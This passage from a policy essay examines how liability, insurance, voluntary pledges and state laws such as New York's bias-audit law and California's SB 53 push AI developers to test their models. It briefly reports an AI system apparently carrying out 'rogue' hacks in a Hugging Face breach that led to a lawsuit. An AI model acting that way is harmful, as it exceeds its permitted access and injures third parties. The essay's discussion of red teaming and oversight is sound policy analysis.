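Weil sees two weaknesses in his plan. Developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, so he would award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The plan also works poorly if developers expect few small accidents before a catastrophe. A theoretical model by Chen et al. partly supports the plan. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can benefit society, but regulation can work better against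 extreme risks.

Weil would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. The amount would depend on the capabilities the developer expected before training, and then on the capabilities it measured before release. This is the part of his plan most likely to lead to testing, because nobody could set the amount for a release without a capability test. Developers would save money if the test understated what their models could do, so outsiders would need to run or at least check it.

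### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) bases its proposal on the law for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability for an accident. Trout proposes making the developers of the most advanced models liable for any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they could claim only from the developer and only up to a cap. The developer would have to buy insurance for these claims.

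The cap and the exclusive liability are meant to make the risk insurable. Without a cap, the premium would be prohibitive. If victims could also sue cloud providers and business customers, the same disaster could lead to claims on many policies at once. But exclusive liability would also give business customers less reason to test how they use a model.

Trout suggests that a liability cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to build less rather than take more care. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could cover only about a tenth of that amount, so developers or the government would have to cover the rest. Kierans and colleagues note that capping liability for nuclear power doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do.

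The nuclear industry shows that insurers can inspect dangerous plants closely. One insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers operators' liability to the public and sends specialized engineers to examine their plants. Operators that insure through an industry-owned company must join a separate institute that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's top two executives lost their jobs. Because that regulator also licenses and inspects every plant, it's hard to tell how much safety the insurers added.

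The government priced its part of the program less well. It charged operators a fee for federal indemnity equal to a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same output. An AI fee based only on the computing power used for training would have the same flaw, since no test result could lower it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory government insurance program for disasters that private insurers can't cover. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based partly on how risky surveyed experts thought it was. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. Developers might then publish more evaluations to convince outside experts that their models were safe. For the risk of human extinction, the fee would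 effectively be a tax, because no one would survive to receive a payout.

### How an insurer could require tests

Insurance adds little to what a developer can pay for the worst disasters. In the first example, a $20 billion policy would let victims collect at most 7% of their losses, up from 5%. For losses this large, insurance is useful mainly if the insurer makes the developer safer.

An insurer can ask what tests a company has run and refuse to cover it until it runs more. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require evaluations and red teaming, and use the scores to set premiums in place of the claims history they lack.

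Suppose a company wants $10 million of cover for its AI customer-service agent. From a questionnaire, the insurer guesses that there is a 5% chance of having to pay the full amount, so it expects to pay $500,000. If a $60,000 red-teaming exercise lowers that estimate to 2%, and the premium falls by the same $300,000 as the expected claims, the company saves $240,000 after paying for the test. But if the exercise raises the estimate to 8%, the premium rises by $300,000. A company that suspects its agent is unsafe won't volunteer for the test, so the insurer has to require it of every applicant.

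The insurer can also make the policy depend on later audits. Trout and colleagues consider an annual questionnaire too infrequent for AI agents, because the length of the tasks these agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. The policy could require a new evaluation whenever the company changes its model, and the insurer could refuse to pay if the company skipped it.

Insurance exclusions can also create demand for tests. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a supplier's model until they can manage that risk. A business that had to bear those losses would have more reason to test the models it buys or to ask its suppliers for test results.

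An insurer also has a strong reason to judge evaluations carefully, because it loses money if it accepts a bad one. Outside firms that test AI systems risk their reputations, but they usually don't pay for accidents they fail to predict.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance for AI accidents still comes from policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, according to one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. An insurer that hasn't asked whether a customer uses AI can hardly have required the customer to test it.

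Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, issued generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has its own exclusion. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so catastrophes already had little cover.

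An AI exclusion can strengthen a rich developer's incentive to test, because the developer then pays for accidents itself. A small vendor might go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. But large customers often won't buy from a vendor that lacks liability insurance. If they insist that the insurance cover AI, the vendor will have to find a specialist insurer and meet any testing requirements that insurer sets.

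Specialist cover is growing. Armilla launched AI liability insurance with backing from the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly that July. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, which almost certainly requires measuring that performance first.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. They found that specialists were concentrating on different dangers, such as false statements by chatbots or deepfake fraud. They relied mainly on insurers' public statements, and they warn that a policy's wording may provide less cover than the marketing suggests. A product page that promises cover for chatbot errors also doesn't show how much testing the insurer requires.

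AIUC sells insurance alongside audits against its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Insurers took a similar approach in 1894, when concern about electrical fires led them to found Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment. Its mark became a condition of getting insurance and later part of the law. AIUC may be tempted to make its standard easy to meet to sell more policies, though the insurers behind those policies will lose money if certified agents keep failing.

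### When does insurance make companies safer?

Insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care, an effect economists call moral hazard. It reduces harm only if the insurer's tests and requirements more than make up for that effect.

Cyber insurance shows how insurers can fail to prevent harm. For years they relied heavily on annual questionnaires and trusted the answers. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on an Illinois electronics manufacturer, Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had falsely claimed to use multifactor authentication throughout its systems. They agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers avoided the claim, but its questionnaire had not prevented the attack. Insurers also had less to learn from because lawyers were reluctant to have investigators write reports.

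Competition makes it harder for insurers to be strict. An insurer that demands an expensive test may lose the customer to a rival that doesn't, and critics of regulation by insurance cite cases in which insurers charged too little to win business. Cyber insurers did become stricter after ransomware losses jumped around 2020, raising prices and, in many cases, requiring multifactor authentication. But they had already paid many claims by then, and an insurer of trillion-dollar disasters can't wait for claims before deciding what to require.

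*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to explain why insurers succeed in some markets and fail in others. Trout, who now works for AIUC, argues that they can succeed only where something makes companies careless in a way that an insurer can correct. Trout expected the cause among AI developers to be their inability to pay, but came to put more weight on the race between them and on their founders' overconfidence. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

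The insurer must also be able to change what the developers it insures do, and find it worth the effort. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish ordinary product failures. A single specialist insurer, preferably owned by the developers it insures, could fund safety research without worrying that rivals would copy it.

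Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government action, and recommends a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes and bar each of them from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owns alone. A broad requirement that companies could meet with shallow cover would be worse. Congress may not pass either kind. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025, and they thought comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risk were unlikely within five to ten years.

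Even Trout's preferred insurer would have a limit on its losses. If that limit were $20 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $1 trillion. Trout argues that precautions against the smaller disaster should also help prevent the larger one. This is plausible for a flaw such as weak containment, which could lead to either, but less so for a danger that appears only in much more capable models.

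The insurer would also need to know what to inspect. Nuclear engineers can trace how a cooling failure might lead to a meltdown and inspect the pumps and valves that are supposed to prevent it. AI evaluators can measure how often a model misbehaves in the situations they think to test, but they don't yet have a comparable account of how a model would cause a catastrophe.

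## Does litigation produce more testing than voluntary commitments or regulation?

A lawsuit usually follows an injury, and it rarely specifies in advance which tests a developer should run. Companies can also promise to test, as 16 did in commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, or legislators can require testing. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Lawsuit | Voluntary commitment | Regulation |
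|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Injuries that someone can trace and sue over | Whatever the company chooses, often catastrophic misuse | Whatever the law lists, such as bias in hiring or disasters costing over $1 billion |
| When it acts | After harm, though fear of a suit can act earlier | Before release, if the company keeps its promise | Usually before release or use |
| How exactly it says what to test | Hardly at all, because a jury decides later what was reasonable | Loosely, and the company can rewrite it | From a set formula (New York City) to a plan the developer writes itself (California) |
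| Who checks | Plaintiffs' lawyers and experts | Mostly the company | A regulator, an outside auditor or nobody in particular |
| Cost of breach | Damages, occasionally hundreds of millions of dollars | Embarrassment, or a suit for deception | Fines, from $500 in New York City to 3% of worldwide revenue in the EU |

Researchers have counted how many companies kept their White House pledges and how many obeyed New York City's law. Nobody has a comparable count for lawsuits, so their effect on chatbot testing has to be inferred from dates and public statements.

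### When is a rule better than a lawsuit?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between the two. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm, or when they would probably escape suit. Liability also has lower administrative costs, because courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to inspect even companies that never hurt anyone.

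For a biased hiring tool, most of this favors regulation. Rejected applicants seldom learn that a program scored them, so they probably won't sue the vendor. A small vendor may also be unable to pay thousands of people. The vendor knows its own program best, but a regulator needs little technical knowledge to require a comparison of pass rates. That comparison costs far less than the Workday case, where the plaintiffs apparently still had no statistics on age after more than three years.

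Liability looks better than regulation for dealing with a chatbot that encourages suicide. The developer can study millions of conversations that no regulator sees. A death is hard to overlook, the messages often survive, and a large developer can pay damages. Lawsuits are expensive, but a regulator would have to revise its tests with every new kind of model. The case for liability is weaker for slow harms such as emotional dependence, which few people will trace to a chatbot or sue over.

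There are good reasons to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such a model could do more harm than its developer can pay for, and a bad enough disaster might leave nobody able to sue. Few companies build these models, so inspecting them all needn't cost much. Regulation is difficult because developers understand their models better than officials do, although governments know more about some dangers, such as weapons.

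*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why it is often best to use both regulation and liability. In the model, a regulator can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones, so it has to set one standard for all. Liability lets each company respond to its own risk, but the incentive is too weak because a company may escape suit or go bankrupt.

Suppose vendor A's product could do $4 million of harm and vendor B's could do $196 million. If a vendor spends *x* million dollars on testing and fixes, the probability of harm is 1/(1 + *x*), so spending nothing makes harm certain and spending $1 million halves the risk. Victims who sue recover their full losses, but only one in four sues. The total cost in the table includes the harm still expected after testing and fixes.

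| Rule | A spends | B spends | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1 million | $13 million | $30 million |
| One standard for both, no lawsuits | $9 million | $9 million | $38 million |
| Lawsuits only | $0 | $6 million | $38 million |
| Lawsuits plus a $1 million minimum | $1 million | $6 million | $37 million |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $200 million |

Regulation and liability together do slightly better than either alone. The best legal minimum is much lower when lawsuits are available, because the fear of being sued makes B do more than the minimum. If nobody could sue, the regulator would have to go back to the $9 million standard. Shavell's result therefore supports a modest testing requirement for ordinary harms, backed by lawsuits, and a demanding one for harms that lawsuits can't address.

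### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments at the White House's request. The commitments included red-teaming their models, reporting the safety evaluations they had conducted and protecting their models from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

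*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from their pledges, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored 13%.

The results for testing were worse than the average suggests. Seven of the 16 companies showed that they had done internal red teaming, and eight showed that they had used outside red teamers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risks named in the pledge, which ranged from biological weapons to discrimination. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five had published safety evaluations of their leading model.

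A company could have kept its commitments and still scored low. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, so a company that tested privately would have scored zero. The wording was also vague about how much red teaming was enough, and the two researchers who scored each answer initially disagreed about a quarter of the time.

A high score doesn't prove that the pledge led to more testing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. But most of the members build the most advanced models, and they may have tested just as much without a pledge. The pledges also covered only very capable models, so they didn't apply to vendors of ordinary hiring software.

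Some voluntary testing has expanded since 2024. At the end of that year, Wang and colleagues could find only OpenAI and Anthropic sharing private safety information with the US government, under agreements that let it test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The government can be a more independent tester than the developer, but it still needs the developer's consent.

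### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about bad results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capability levels, and implied that it would stop development if it couldn't provide them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

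This commitment had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons so that it could meet its standard. It also supported a long laboratory trial because its models were passing the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

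On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Protection against theft by the most capable governments, for example, is now an industry recommendation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

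The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from reaching clear conclusions about its own models. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Litigation creates much the same problem by penalizing companies for damaging test reports, but Anthropic had set the policy's penalty itself and could remove it.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. An outside expert must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the public version. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework", but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They also point out that an escape clause had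 always let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals didn't match them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and the new reports contain more information than the old policy required. But if a company can withdraw a pledge when keeping it becomes expensive, outsiders have little assurance that it will keep the pledge in those cases. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

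### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the best-studied legal duty to test AI systems. An employer can't use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The law specifies that the auditor must calculate the same ratio of selection rates as in the four-fifths check. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a program that does badly. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a vendor could comply fully without testing for the age bias that Workday's plaintiffs allege.

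For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have had to publish anything, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

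New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two in two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline, 75% didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

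The penalties help explain why employers could ignore the law. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. A full year of violations could cost about $547,000, but only if the city noticed and pursued every one. If an employer sees a 1% chance of being caught and fined $50,000, its expected fine is $500, which is probably less than the cost of the audit. Publishing a low ratio would also give rejected applicants free evidence for a discrimination suit.

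New York City's experience shows that a testing requirement can achieve little when it is poorly enforced, but not that such requirements can't work. Massachusetts obtained much more from a single lender, Earnest, by investigating it and negotiating annual tests. But that took investigators' time for just one company, while New York's law applies to every employer that uses such a tool in the city.

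*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but can become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better but require a regulator that can judge what companies do. For frontier models, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding specific rules later. New York City's choice of a specific rule seems reasonable for a product simpler than a frontier model, but the city barely enforced it.

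### What the newer AI laws require

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest testing requirement for general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2, 2026, the European Commission can enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $40 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.2 billion.

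Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still binds it. According to CSIS, the EU rules cover more models than the American state laws do, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The enforcement power is too new for there to be a count like New York City's. The act also regulates hiring tools, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

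California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of tests to developers. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls this approach an attempt to gather evidence before legislators write more detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies are supposed to verify what they claim.

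SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers already did. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a company that discloses the necessary information in its system cards already meets the reporting requirement. The law may matter more because it makes it harder for these developers to stop and binds any competitor that made no voluntary commitments. Anthropic cites the law as evidence that voluntary frameworks influenced legislation, and it is probably right.

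An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Later state bills put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and letting developers keep their risk assessments of internal models from the public. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

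In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires developers to do little more than adopt a plan and be honest about it. If the complaint is right, even a requirement that a developer designs for itself can reveal a missing safeguard. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

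The Hugging Face breach exposed a larger gap in SB 53, which didn't cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. In November, California sued OpenAI over the testing that led to the breach. The state could thus sue over a kind of accident that legislators hadn't provided for, but it didn't do so until four months after the breach.

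New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It creates an office to oversee developers, who must report serious incidents within 72 hours. CSIS reports that the bill's sponsors originally wanted mandatory outside audits, but the proposal met fierce opposition and was left out of the final law. California's legislators also added and then removed an audit requirement. Illinois became the only state to require such audits when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

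Colorado tried to regulate bias more broadly with a 2024 law that would have required developers of AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses using these systems would have had to assess the systems' effects every year. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and Dunne lists Colorado among the states that then rolled back or narrowed AI legislation because of federal pressure. Vendors that prepared for the original law got little from the expense, and others may wait before complying with the next one.

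Nobody can yet say whether the frontier laws have increased testing, because most of them copy existing practice and several are less than a year old. None of the state laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release, which drug companies must do.

### How promises and statutes become evidence

A voluntary promise can help or hurt a developer in court. A developer that promised to red-team each model for self-harm risks can use the test records as evidence of reasonable care, but if it skipped the tests, plaintiffs can show jurors the promise. Plaintiffs can also cite other companies' promises. Once a dozen companies have said they test for a danger, another will find it harder to argue that no reasonable developer would test for it.

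A false promise can also lead to a suit for deception. States filed eight such suits against OpenAI in October 2026. SB 53 goes further by prohibiting materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

These rules strengthen the promises companies have made, but they also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic now describes its most ambitious plans as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Anthropic gives other reasons for the change, but a missed goal would be much weaker evidence of deception than a broken pledge.

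Breaking a statute can make negligence easier to prove. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights required by law. New York's highest court held that driving without them was negligent in itself. Under this rule, the statute must have been meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, and the violation must have caused the injury. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

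Those conditions limit how much SB 53 can help injured people. The catastrophic risks it addresses involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a family suing over one suicide could hardly argue that the law was meant to prevent that death. The family also can't sue directly under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce its penalties, according to National Law Review. SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, is more useful to them. It lets an injured user sue over a violation for at least $1,000, but while it requires a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, it doesn't require testing whether the protocol works.

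Obeying a statute usually isn't a complete defense. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label, but the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of about $6.7 million because the manufacturer could have strengthened the label. A developer that completes every test required by law can therefore still lose if a reasonable company would have done more, which is how liability adds to a low legal minimum in Shavell's model.

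California has applied the same idea to voluntary audits. SB 813 once proposed legal protection in exchange for certification, but it now makes an audit by a state-approved body "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer can show the audit to a jury, and the plaintiffs can argue that it was too shallow. That gives the developer a reason to choose a demanding auditor, at least if it expects to be sued.

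Records that a regulator requires can also help plaintiffs. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. If someone later suffers a similar injury, the report will help show that the developer knew of the danger. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments of internal models, but this confidentiality doesn't by itself protect a developer's own copies from discovery. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets those who win a retaliation suit recover their legal fees. These employees' testimony could reveal tests that a company never wrote up.

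### Attempts to block state laws and lawsuits

The federal government has tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to create a task force that would challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a lawyer writing for Bloomberg Government noted that companies would still face product liability and consumer claims.

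Only Congress can override, or preempt, state law across the board. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Dunne, it would adopt the approach of California, New York and Illinois at the federal level, require independent audits by federally licensed organizations, and preempt other state law. Only Illinois requires audits now, so the draft would extend that requirement to developers in the other 49 states.

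The case for a single national rule is fairly strong for frontier models. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A model is the same in every state, so a developer gains little by writing up one evaluation in several formats, and the people doing that work could be running another test. A federal agency can also hire specialists and use classified information about weapons. But Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, and the three states' laws already share definitions, so the burden may be smaller than you would expect from the number of bills.

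Two Supreme Court cases show why it matters what replaces state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law barred most injury claims over a heart catheter that had gone through the government's full premarket review, a process that took regulators an average of 1,200 hours. The statute preempted state "requirements" that differed from federal ones, and the Court read that word to include the duties juries enforce in tort cases. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let claims over a pacemaker proceed because regulators had checked only that it resembled devices already on the market.

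Blocking lawsuits is easier to justify when a regulator has examined the safety evidence as thoroughly as in *Riegel*. If Congress preempted tort claims and required developers only to publish a plan of their own choosing, developers would lose one reason to test, and the publication requirement would do little to replace it. The wording of a bill therefore matters, because a ban on state AI statutes might leave injury claims intact, while a ban on state "requirements" could block them too.

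Other proposals would protect developers from suits. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes, and Ball would offer similar protection to developers that accept private oversight. He wants this oversight to do two things that lawsuits do poorly. Overseers would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, because rules tied to a particular kind of model can become obsolete within months. He also argues that an intermediary could let developers share safety research without breaking antitrust law.

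SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, would have required less of developers in return for protection from liability. Frontier developers would not have been liable for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, provided they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Supporters could argue that a developer shouldn't be ruined by a criminal's misuse of a generally useful product, and that fear of lawsuits might keep valuable models off the market.

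Shavell's second factor, the ability to pay, suggests that this protection would most weaken the incentive to prevent disasters that developers can afford to pay for. A developer liable for a $1 trillion disaster would go bankrupt after paying for only part of it, so liability already gives it too little reason to prevent one. But a developer worth several hundred billion dollars could pay for a $5 billion disaster in full, and the prospect of having to do so gives it a good reason to test for that risk. The bill would remove that reason for any developer that was careless but not reckless.
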